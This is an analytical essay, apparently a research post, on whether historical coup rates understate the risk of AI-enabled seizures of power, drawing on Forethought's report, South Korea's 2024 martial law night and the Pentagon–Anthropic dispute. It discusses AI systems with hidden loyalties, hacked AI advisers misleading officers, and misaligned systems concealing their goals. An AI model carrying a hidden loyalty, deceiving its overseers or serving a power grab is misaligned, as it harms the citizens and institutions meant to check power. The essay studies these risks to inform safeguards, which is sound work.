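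"AI-Enabled Coups", which Forethought published in April 2025, says that all this requires AI far beyond what existed then. AI has improved a great deal since, but mostly at work done on a computer, and no army has robots that could replace its infantry.

The table adds some further differences to Forethought's three. Base rates of coups and breakdowns can say something about the chance of an attempt, *a*, times its chance of success, *s*, but not about how long the new rule lasts. That takes another term, *p*, for the chance that a successful seizure becomes permanent:

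*a* × *s* × *p*

| Feature | Regularity that depended on its absence | Mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers | Plotters fail if the armed forces won't cooperate | Success |
| Machines replace officials | Elected leaders need years to remove the checks on them | Success |
| AI systems have hidden loyalties | Plotters need recruits, who may talk | Attempts and success |
| A few people have far stronger AI | Plotters and their opponents have similar tools | Success |
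| Events move much faster | Gradual takeovers leave time for elections and lawsuits | Success |
| Plotters come from outside the state | Seizures from within are the work of leaders and officers | Attempts |
| The economy doesn't need citizens' labour | Rich democracies survive | Permanence |
| Rule outlasts the ruler | Dictators die or lose their allies | Permanence |

The last column gives only the main effect. Anything that makes success more likely should also tempt more people to try.

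### Machines in place of soldiers

A plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It describes four ways to get control of enough machines. The army might build them to obey one person, a developer might have given them a hidden loyalty, a plotter might hack them, or a plotter might secretly build a private force, which wouldn't require the national army to have automated anything.

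The American government is pushing hard for military AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

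None of this amounts to robot soldiers. A coup would need machines that can guard gates, search buildings and detain people, and a drone that destroys tanks can't do those things. Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, were also not publicly known to be inside any American autonomous weapon in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition is in dispute, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the dispute makes progress harder to track.

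The department's rules guard against machines that act without a human decision, but they do little to prevent a coup by the commander who makes that decision. They require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The rules are also set by a departmental directive, so the secretary can change them as long as he tells the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

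### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea shows how much soldiers' reluctance can matter in a rich democracy. By Treisman's count, it was richer than any democracy that had failed from within, and it had elected its presidents freely since 1987.

At about 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television. A decree banned all political activity from 11 pm, including the National Assembly's. But under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it. To force him to lift it, at least 151 of the 300 legislators had to reach the chamber and vote before the army could stop them.

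Police closed the gates, let legislators through for about half an hour, and closed them again at around 11:37. Some legislators climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Special forces were coming by helicopter, but officers at the command in charge of the capital's airspace withheld clearance for about forty minutes. The first troops landed at around 11:48. Soldiers broke windows to get in, while staff piled up furniture in the corridors and sprayed fire extinguishers.

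The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon phoned him at about 12:30 am and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak's troops never did so, and Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's defence command, told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. At 1:01 am, all 190 legislators present voted to lift martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon agreed to end martial law at about 4:30 am.

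The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The court said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Now suppose that Yoon had commanded machines that obeyed him instantly.

| Step | What happened | With forces that obey instantly |
|---|---|---|
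| Announcement | Legislators and crowds set out for the Assembly | Same |
| Flight | Troops landed about 80 minutes later | They land about 40 minutes sooner |
| Gates | Police let legislators in for half an hour | Machines keep them shut, if Yoon orders it |
| Chamber | Commanders didn't drag anyone out | Machines clear the room |
| Vote | 190 legislators voted at 1:01 am | Probably no vote in the building |
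| Next day | Unions called a general strike and the opposition moved to impeach | Same, at least at first |

Obedient forces would not have fixed Yoon's poor planning. According to Kwak, Yoon gave the order to clear the chamber two hours after declaring martial law on television. Machines could still have carried it out before the vote, but they would have had only half an hour.

With obedient forces, Yoon would probably have prevailed on the first night, but he would still have been unpopular, and the leader of his own party had condemned martial law almost at once. The legislators could have tried to meet somewhere else. To stay in power, Yoon would still have needed officials to run the ministries and workers to end the strike, unless machines could replace them too.

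A model like Treisman's would give the same risk for both versions of the night, because South Korea's income, growth and years of democracy are the same in each. The model has no variable for whether soldiers can refuse orders, and didn't need one because they could in every case in the data.

The result would be different again if the machines obeyed the law instead of the president. South Korea's constitution doesn't let a president use martial law to suspend the legislature, so machines that followed it should have let the legislators in. But Yoon insisted that he was acting lawfully, and machines at the gate would have had minutes to judge a claim that the Constitutional Court took four months to reject.

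### Who may limit military AI

Forethought says that today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and that their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To prevent coups, autonomous systems would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a leader insisted it was legal. A dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic is some evidence of how a government reacts when a supplier sets its own limits.

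In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, February 2026), by the company's chief executive, objects to such weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable for them. It also argues that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops exercise every day. The statement doesn't mention coups, but Kwak's soldiers stayed out of the chamber because they exercised that judgement.

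Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, calling the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during a military operation. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

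Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

The government and Anthropic disagree less about who commands the military than the lawsuits suggest. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Anthropic also said that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

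The dispute makes it more plausible that, as Forethought worries, a government in a hurry will resist built-in limits on what its systems will do. According to Amodei, the department will contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's refusal may therefore turn out like Elliot Richardson's in 1973, which alerted the public but left the government free to look for someone else to do the job. The dispute doesn't show that anyone is planning a coup, and the department has an ordinary military reason to want weapons that work when it needs them. Concern about coups also gives the department an argument, because a company that can switch off an army's machines has a dangerous power of its own.

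A rule that allows only lawful uses of AI excludes a coup on paper, but in practice its effect depends on who decides what is lawful at the time. Yoon, for example, said that his declaration of martial law was lawful.

### Officials and hidden loyalties

Replacing officials with AI would help most with a gradual takeover. Elected leaders who dismantled democracy usually needed years, partly because they had to find loyal people to run ministries, courts and election commissions. Forethought also notes that governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could investigate every opponent for every minor offence. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told 80,000 Hours that automation could also leave the public less informed, since there may be no good way for an AI system to blow the whistle.

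Governments have only begun to automate work of this kind. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a trial in which AI manages the classification of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The stated purpose is to fix outdated procedures, and there is no sign that one person controls the system. Still, an official who decides what stays secret sometimes notices an illegal order. Even a president who can dismiss officials at will would benefit from automation if loyal and competent replacements are scarce.

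Hidden loyalties would undermine a different safeguard, which is that plotters have to recruit people and every recruit might talk. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of exposing the plot, the chance that someone does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing a plot (an invented figure), a plot involving fifty people has a 64% chance of exposure, while one involving three has a 6% chance. Plots that leak seldom become attempts, so AI systems with hidden loyalties could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. Openly obedient systems would also save a plotter some recruiting, but other people would at least know whom the systems obeyed.

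In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI systems trained to deceive did so in basic ways that were easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. It expects hiding one to become easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI, because fewer people would be able to see what had changed. A loyalty could then pass from one generation of systems to the next, and reach the army long after its origin had become impossible to trace. Auditors might still catch it if developers gave them enough access.

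Nobody has found a hidden loyalty in an AI system used by any army or government. This is good evidence that nobody has used one to stage a coup, but weaker evidence that none exists, because a well-hidden loyalty would stay undetected until the person it serves used it.

### Exclusive access and speed

In most coups, the plotters and the defenders draw on the same army and have similar weapons, so the outcome depends largely on whom people decide to support. A group with far better AI than everyone else could win with much less support, for instance by disabling its opponents' communications or forging evidence that the army had already changed sides.

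A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. That probably made an attack by outsiders harder, but it also let one company decide who could prepare first. Still, many people in many organisations had access, whereas Forethought's scenarios involve a single executive or president, and rival companies had strong reasons to catch up.

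The danger of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If a company is six months ahead and progress then becomes ten times faster, its six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. Forethought expects something like this once AI can automate AI research. Hadshar is more cautious about the size of the jump, but she expects significant gaps between developers even without a dramatic one.

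Greater speed would matter mainly for gradual takeovers, because abrupt coups are already fast. Yoon's attempt was over in six hours. If a president needs four years to capture the courts and election bodies, and the country votes every two years, voters get at least one chance to interrupt. If AI cut the four years to six months, they might get none. A judge might block some steps within days, but the appeals could outlast the takeover. An appeals court found the National Guard's deployment to Los Angeles unlawful sixteen months after the troops were sent.

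Institutions may slow a seizure of power even when the AI is fast. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the command two months after Hegseth announced it. AI could write the plans in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the drones, test them and persuade rival parts of the military to give up control. AI should therefore speed up hacking and propaganda first, and anything that needs factories last. The exception would be a plotter whose machines could also build the hardware.

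### Plotters from outside the state

Soldiers and sitting leaders carry out most seizures of power from within because they control armed people. Company executives lack that control, which probably explains their absence from Treisman's list of breakdowns better than any special respect for democracy does. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they would show restraint if they had the means.

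AI could give company executives the means to seize power. In Forethought's scenarios, a company might supply the army with systems that secretly obey the company's chief executive, or replace its own workforce with machines and then use them to make weapons. This would raise the number of attempts by adding a new group of possible plotters. A forecaster can't estimate that increase from the frequency of military coups, or even of self-coups.

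In late 2026 the American state is still more powerful than AI companies. In February, by Amodei's account, the Defense Department and other security agencies used Anthropic's model extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The government nevertheless cut the company off. Anthropic went to court, as a company that depends on the state's protection would, and says there that the designation has cost it billions of dollars. This episode is only indirect evidence about the future, because the scenarios concern a company whose AI is much better than its rivals', whereas the department had three other suppliers under contract.

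Influence from outside the state might also be hard to recognise as a seizure. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines a country that still holds elections, but where parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. A few executives then make most of the important decisions. A dataset that records who won each election and whether they took office might still classify such a country as a democracy for years.

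### Citizens whose labour is no longer needed

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a broader argument, that automation could remove the conditions on which democracy rests. He reviewed the literature on why elites ever agreed to share power and concluded that it was mostly because they needed people:

- Rulers needed mass armies, and it was easier to raise them from men who could vote. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars.
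- Governments needed taxes to pay for those wars, and taxpayers demanded votes in return.
- Industrial employers needed educated workers, which gave workers bargaining power.

Economic growth also helped democracy by often reducing inequality, which gave the rich less to fear from voters who might tax them. They also had less to fear if they could move their wealth abroad, which is difficult when that wealth is an oil field. Automated armies and factories would need few people, and wealth might come to depend on data centres that are as hard to move as oil fields. Von Knebel expects AI to increase growth but doubts that this would protect democracy as earlier growth did.

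He also thinks democracies could lose an advantage over their rivals. The Soviet Union struggled to gather and process enough information to plan its economy centrally. AI could do this for a dictator, and he thinks democracies are more likely to lose this advantage than any other he considers.

Von Knebel is sensibly selective about the theories he accepts, and finds little support for the popular idea that rulers granted rights because they feared armed citizens. He also allows that war taxes might still give citizens some leverage, and that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to the public, though with an obvious downside. But his paper reviews other people's theories without running new tests of them, and he accepts that the small number of cases and the many confounding factors make it hard to generalise.

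The argument is weakest where it infers how democracy survives from how it began. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and much of Europe did so after the Cold War, yet their elections continued as before. A need for mass armies may have helped to create democracy without being necessary to keep it. The argument about workers is stronger because rich countries have always needed them, so nobody has seen what happens when that need ends.

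If von Knebel is right about labour, a country growing richer through machines would look safer in Treisman's model even as its citizens lost their leverage.

This feature is still some way off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level. In 2025 Forethought cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1, but such robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. For now, a general strike is a serious threat to anyone seizing power. Strikes usually come after a seizure has begun, as they did in South Korea, so losing them would mainly make a seizure harder to reverse. A seizure would also be more likely to succeed if plotters no longer had to expect a strike.

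### Rule that outlasts the ruler

Most dictatorships have been vulnerable to the dictator's death. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections nineteen months later. Some regimes survive a succession, as North Korea's has twice, but each handover gives insiders a chance to change course. A dictator also depends on generals and officials who may turn on him.

A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might avoid these dangers. Forethought suggests that he could replace even his closest allies with machines and leave AI systems to pursue his goals after his death. Von Knebel similarly expects automated armies to make coups against autocrats less likely. Coups could then become rarer because autocrats are harder to remove, and a forecaster who counts only coups could mistake the decline for an improvement.

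Permanence doesn't change the chance of a seizure, but it changes how much that chance matters. Suppose a democracy breaks down with a yearly probability *h*, and a dictatorship returns to democracy with a yearly probability *r*. If both stay constant, the share of time the country spends under dictatorship in the long run is

*h* / (*h* + *r*)

With Treisman's 0.04% for *h*, a country whose dictatorships last twenty years on average (*r* = 5%) spends about 0.8% of its time under one. If they last a thousand years (*r* = 0.1%), the share rises to 29%, although democracy is no more likely to break down. Both values of *r* are invented, but only something like the first could have come from the historical record.

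This feature is the furthest from anything that exists. It would take AI that could run an army and an economy and keep following a dead person's wishes through decades of repairs, upgrades and replacement. Developers now replace their models every few months, and nobody has been able to observe whether a system's goals would survive even one human generation. Rivals abroad could also bring down such a regime, as foreign armies have brought down many dictators, unless it had already become too strong for them.

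## The argument that history understates the risk

A plotter with obedient machines, few accomplices and better tools than anyone else should succeed more often than plotters used to. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both reason roughly like this. In steps, the argument is:

1. Coups in stable democracies failed, or nobody tried them, because plotters needed many people to cooperate and couldn't count on them.
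2. Advanced AI can remove that need.
3. No past plotter had any way to do without those people.
4. So the frequency of past seizures is too low to use for AI-enabled ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. The premises need testing too, because they fit some kinds of seizure much better than others.

### Why soldiers join or refuse

Scholars agree that a coup needs cooperation, but they disagree about why people give it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied all known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*, thinks a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers want to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they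 expect the others to join. Singh rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

Singh argues that plotters seize radio stations mainly to persuade other officers that the coup has already succeeded. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, he criticised Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, for announcing an uprising on Twitter at five in the morning. He said that even a viral tweet reaches only about 2% of the population over five days. A broadcast reaches everyone in the army at once, and everyone knows that the others have heard it.

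Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. His statistical evidence is weaker. Sutton (2016) points out in a review that it rests on two patterns: coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. But a general may command more troops than a captain, so the first pattern would fit the battle theory just as well.

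Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, finds Singh's theory useful but thinks it leaves out loyalty. In July 1944 German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived, nobody believed them, because everyone assumed ordinary soldiers would stay loyal to him. In February 1936 rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo and had sympathisers among the generals, until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. In both cases officers were guessing what others would do, as Singh says, but their guesses depended on whom the others revered.

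Loyalty to a constitution could work in the same way. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, compared nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The three leaders who succeeded, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, had the army's support. Five of the six who failed didn't, including Donald Trump, whose senior officers cited their oath to the Constitution. The sixth was El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, who entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him, so obedient troops weren't enough that time. (The next year his party won control of the legislature and replaced the judges who heard constitutional cases.)

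Nine cases can't show that armies decide the outcome. In Ecuador in 2005, the army abandoned the president only after Congress had voted to remove him and he had refused to leave. It may have been following the likely winner, the law or both.

Some armies also obey a president who tries to seize power. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) argues that weak, apolitical armies are the most likely to help, partly because their officers think that refusing an order would be meddling in politics. Tunisia's army shut down parliament for President Kais Saied in 2021, and a general later questioned whether calling the order unconstitutional would have been acceptable. Machines would have added little to Saied's chances, since the army already obeyed him. They would make the most difference where soldiers would otherwise refuse. American officers probably would refuse a plainly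 illegal order from a president, though they might be more willing to obey one that looked legal.

### What obedient machines would change

A small example shows why it matters whether soldiers follow the expected winner or their own loyalties. Suppose an army has ten units. One will join a coup once it sees one other unit join, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. The tenth won't move without orders. Nobody moves first, so there is no coup. If machines that obey the plotter replace the tenth unit, they move first, the most willing human unit follows, then the next, until all ten have joined.

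If the nine human units are loyal to the constitution whatever the others do, the plotter has one unit against nine and loses. Automating a tenth of an army could be enough for a coup if Singh is right, but if loyalty decides the outcome, the plotter needs far more machines or some way to disable everyone else's.

On AXRP, Tom Davidson gave a similar example in which 10% of an army's AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% are built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The 10% would win because nobody would oppose them, so making AI systems passive does not necessarily make them safe.

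Machines in the chain of ten units can also help the defence. Suppose a human unit starts the coup, but the unit that would have joined after seeing three others has been replaced by machines that follow the law. The coup stalls at three units, because the unit after the machines is waiting for a fourth to join. Seizing a radio station wouldn't help the plotter recruit the machines, since their behaviour doesn't depend on who is winning.

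AI could also change what human officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support. Singh thinks social media can't deliver a simultaneous message like this. The message would work better on officers who want to be on the winning side than on those who would refuse to join even a winning coup.

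### Whether AI can remove the need for helpers

Soldiers can refuse to take part on the night of a coup. If machines replace them, a plotter still needs people to design, buy, test and repair the machines, at least until AI can do that too. Those people could also refuse, but they would have to do so months or years earlier, when nobody has given an illegal order and the request looks like ordinary procurement. Refusing would therefore become harder to justify well before plotters stopped needing human cooperation.

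Law and design could keep some of the old obstacles in place. Forethought suggests that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons for a coup. Different officers could each control a small group, or large groups could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto. It also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, and that each should have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Buying from several suppliers would help only if they didn't all use the same AI company's systems to design their products.

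A determined president might remove such protections. Forethought accepts this but thinks many leaders are opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy and wouldn't dismantle a series of safeguards to make it easy. This guess about character is plausible, but nobody can check it against past leaders, because none of them had the opportunity.

Fear that the AI would turn on them might also deter some plotters. Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but a system that hid such goals wouldn't deter anyone. Someone about to lose office and face prison might also accept a risk that a secure president wouldn't.

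AI can probably remove much of the need for helpers eventually, but for the argument to apply to a thirty-year forecast, this has to happen within thirty years, in the country concerned, and in a form that one person controls.

### Earlier technologies that were supposed to change politics

No past plotter had robot soldiers. But people have often thought that a new technology had freed plotters or rulers from the old limits, and they have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong.

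In 1931 the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that a small trained force could take over even a well-governed modern state by capturing its telephone exchanges, power stations and railways, whatever the public thought. He was right about tactics, since plotters went on seizing telephone exchanges and radio stations for decades. But he overestimated the danger to well-governed countries, which had almost no coups even as they came to depend much more on such systems.

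George Orwell made a similar argument about earlier technology in a 1939 book review. He wrote that people had sooner or later resisted or overthrown every past tyranny, but that modern dictatorships were unprecedented because radio, censorship, standardised schooling and the secret police had changed everything. He added that nobody yet knew how well mass persuasion would work. The German army's loyalty in 1944 suggests that he had a point. However, East Germany's regime collapsed in autumn 1989 even though its secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers. The government could identify its opponents through surveillance, but it still needed people willing to shoot them, and in Leipzig the security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march.

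Radio helped defenders as well as plotters. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast that conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

China built a very effective system of internet censorship, although many people had expected the internet to make censorship hopeless. Bill Clinton had joked in 2000 that China might as well try to nail jello to the wall. In Turkey, newer media helped defeat a coup in 2016. The plotters captured a major television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can hardly hope to silence the other side, and that Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is a little dated.

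Some technologies have changed who holds power. 80,000 Hours cites the printing press, which helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines, which shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Both changes were large, but they took generations and didn't give any one person control of a state.

Radio, surveillance and the internet changed how rulers and plotters reached or watched people, but those people could still refuse to cooperate. AI used for propaganda, spying or planning may prove more powerful, but it is the same sort of change, and the mixed record of the earlier technologies is a reason for caution about its effects. Machines that replace soldiers and officials would be different because they would remove the people who could refuse to take part.

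The danger that a misaligned AI will turn on the plotter using it has a partial precedent. Medieval rulers in the Middle East bought enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because men with no local ties seemed more dependable than the rulers' own subjects. In 1250, soon after the death of an Egyptian sultan who had relied on them heavily, Mamluks killed his heir and took control of the country.

### From "unprecedented" to "more likely"

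Even if all three premises are true, they don't show whether to adjust the historical frequencies up or down, because governments, courts and rival officers would also have AI. The argument also needs the premise that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

Uncertainty about AI's effect also supports the argument, because it can raise the average estimate of the risk. Treisman's yearly hazard for the United States is 0.04%. If a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to divide that hazard by ten, leave it unchanged or multiply it by ten, the three thirty-year probabilities are 0.12%, 1.2% and 11.3%. Their average is 4.2%, more than three times the middle figure, because a risk near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. The average would stay at 1.2% only if the forecaster thought a tenfold fall was more than nine times as likely as a tenfold rise.

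Novelty alone doesn't raise the estimate. The average went up because the forecaster gave a tenfold rise a one-in-three chance, and the forecaster needs some reason for doing so. Smartphones were unprecedented too, but few people would have thought that they might multiply the risk of an American coup by ten. When the starting figure is this low, however, the reason doesn't have to be conclusive. A fair chance that AI strongly favours attackers is enough to raise the estimate a good deal, even if AI is just as likely to favour defenders.

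### Attack and defence

Attackers could have the advantage of surprise, as well as exclusive access to advanced AI and no recruits who might talk. Forethought points out that raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice. Automated factories could build one quickly with hardly any witnesses. Hackers might also take over many military systems at once, particularly if one AI had designed them all and repeated its mistakes. Defenders would have to protect every system without knowing when the attack would come.

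The usual reply is that courts, legislatures and auditors could have the same tools, and Forethought itself accepts that a small group would find a takeover hard if everyone had powerful AI. It also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A plotter who used such a system in place of accomplices who might have exposed him would still risk exposure, because the system would be designed to report him.

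Wide access isn't a complete answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, because it is uncertain whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities once many people have them. It adds that anyone predicting a catastrophe from concentrated power needs to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. This is a fair demand, and those who predict an AI coup can meet it most easily for an abrupt seizure, which could be over before a court can respond.

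The first serious attempt anywhere would also alert every other country, and armies would change their command systems, as airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks. An advantage that depends on surprise should therefore shrink after its first use. But this would help little if the first attempt succeeded in the country with the most powerful AI.

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends mostly on who controls it. An army of machines that obeys the president helps the attacker if the president is plotting to seize power, but helps the defence if the plotter is a colonel. Forecasters who ask which side AI favours in general are averaging over cases in which it has opposite effects.

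### If AI spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting gradual change. By "normal" they mean that AI isn't a superintelligence that will suddenly remake the world. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains that he separates AI methods from AI applications, and both of these from adoption. A method can improve very fast while the organisations that might use it change slowly. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, this is because people have to turn inventions into products and then reorganise their work around them, and buying more chips doesn't speed that up.

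If this is right, courts and legislatures would have years to adapt, and rivals would have time to catch up with any company that pulled ahead. Armies would replace soldiers with AI slowly, and voters could see it happening. Narayanan also warns, in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, that defences that concentrate power make society less resilient. For example, restricting the best AI to one government project might keep it from terrorists but would give a president the exclusive access that a plotter needs.

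*AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow adoption on average, but that doesn't rule out fast adoption in one place, and a president needs only one automated army to seize power. A company with a large lead in hacking might not need anyone else to adopt its systems at all. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders, because courts and legislatures tend to take up new tools later than companies and armies do. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks of normal AI, and think that such risks matter more if their view is correct. Their essay therefore gives reason to doubt that an abrupt AI-enabled coup will happen in the next few years, but no reason to worry less about an elected leader who uses AI to remove one check after another.

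The essay's main claim is about how fast institutions change, so the great improvement in AI models since it appeared doesn't refute it. For the same reason, its authors thought it strange, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that disappointment with GPT-5 had won people over to their view. Better models would count against the essay if AI began to do the slow work of adoption itself, such as redesigning an agency's procedures or integrating a weapon into an army's command system. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether it is right.

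### Where the argument works

The argument is strongest for a president or prime minister who commands an automated army in a rich democracy. Soldiers there would probably refuse to help the leader seize power, but machines might not, and the legislature would have no army of its own. The historical rate of successful self-coups in such countries would therefore be too low. The upward adjustment should be small while armies still consist mostly of people, and large once machines controlled by one person can hold buildings and detain legislators.

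It is misleading to say that history understates the risk of the head of an AI company seizing power. Executives have never had the means to try, so there is no useful historical rate to correct. An estimate has to come from judgements about how large a lead one company could gain, how long it could keep that lead, and who inside the company would notice a plot.

The argument mostly fails for coups by officers against their own government. If the president controls the machines, a general can't gain control of them by announcing that he has already won, and AI may help the government discover the plot. The past frequency of such coups could then overstate the risk. The argument still applies if the general controls the machines himself.

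Viktor Orbán weakened Hungary's courts and media gradually and didn't need soldiers to do it, so machines that replace soldiers would have made little difference to him. AI could have replaced many of the loyal officials he did need, but legislators would still have had to vote. Past cases of executive aggrandizement are therefore a more useful starting point for estimating the risk of a gradual AI-enabled takeover than past coups are for a coup using robot soldiers, and the historical rate should be adjusted upward by less.

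In poorer and younger democracies, soldiers have often been willing to join a coup or obey a president who staged one. Soldiers' refusal is therefore a weaker obstacle there than in the United States, so replacing them with obedient machines would probably raise the risk by a smaller multiple, though from a much higher starting point.

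## How far the historical record can be rescued

Past rates of coups and democratic breakdown don't apply directly to a president with an automated army, but a forecaster may still be able to use parts of the record. For example, motives for seizing power may not have changed much, and some past rulers needed fewer helpers than the leader of a rich democracy does. A forecaster who uses part of the record has to explain why it should still apply.

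### When past findings carry over

Scientists face the same problem whenever they apply a result from one population to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) observes that researchers usually list "threats" to this step, which makes them look prudent, but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. The paper tries to state those assumptions formally.

In their main example, researchers in Los Angeles run a randomised trial and measure a treatment's effect separately for each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reuse the Los Angeles results and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

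*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that someone imposes the treatment, *z* is age, the sum runs over all ages, and the star marks New York.

A forecaster could try reweighting the nine self-coup attempts that Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze compared. Three of the four leaders with obedient troops succeeded and the other five leaders failed, an overall success rate of one in three. If machines guaranteed obedience, the forecaster would count only the first group, and the estimate would rise to 75%.

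Pearl and Bareinboim have a second example that shows what could be wrong with this. Now the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill has no influence on how anyone responds to the treatment and only tends to go with age. If New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, weighting by skill gives the wrong answer, and the researchers can't discover this from the distribution of skills alone. Soldiers' obedience may be a similar stand-in. Peru's army backed Alberto Fujimori in 1992, but polls also put public support for his closing of Congress at around 80%. Machines would obey an unpopular president too, and his chance of success might be well below 75%. (With only four cases behind it, the figure is very rough anyway.)

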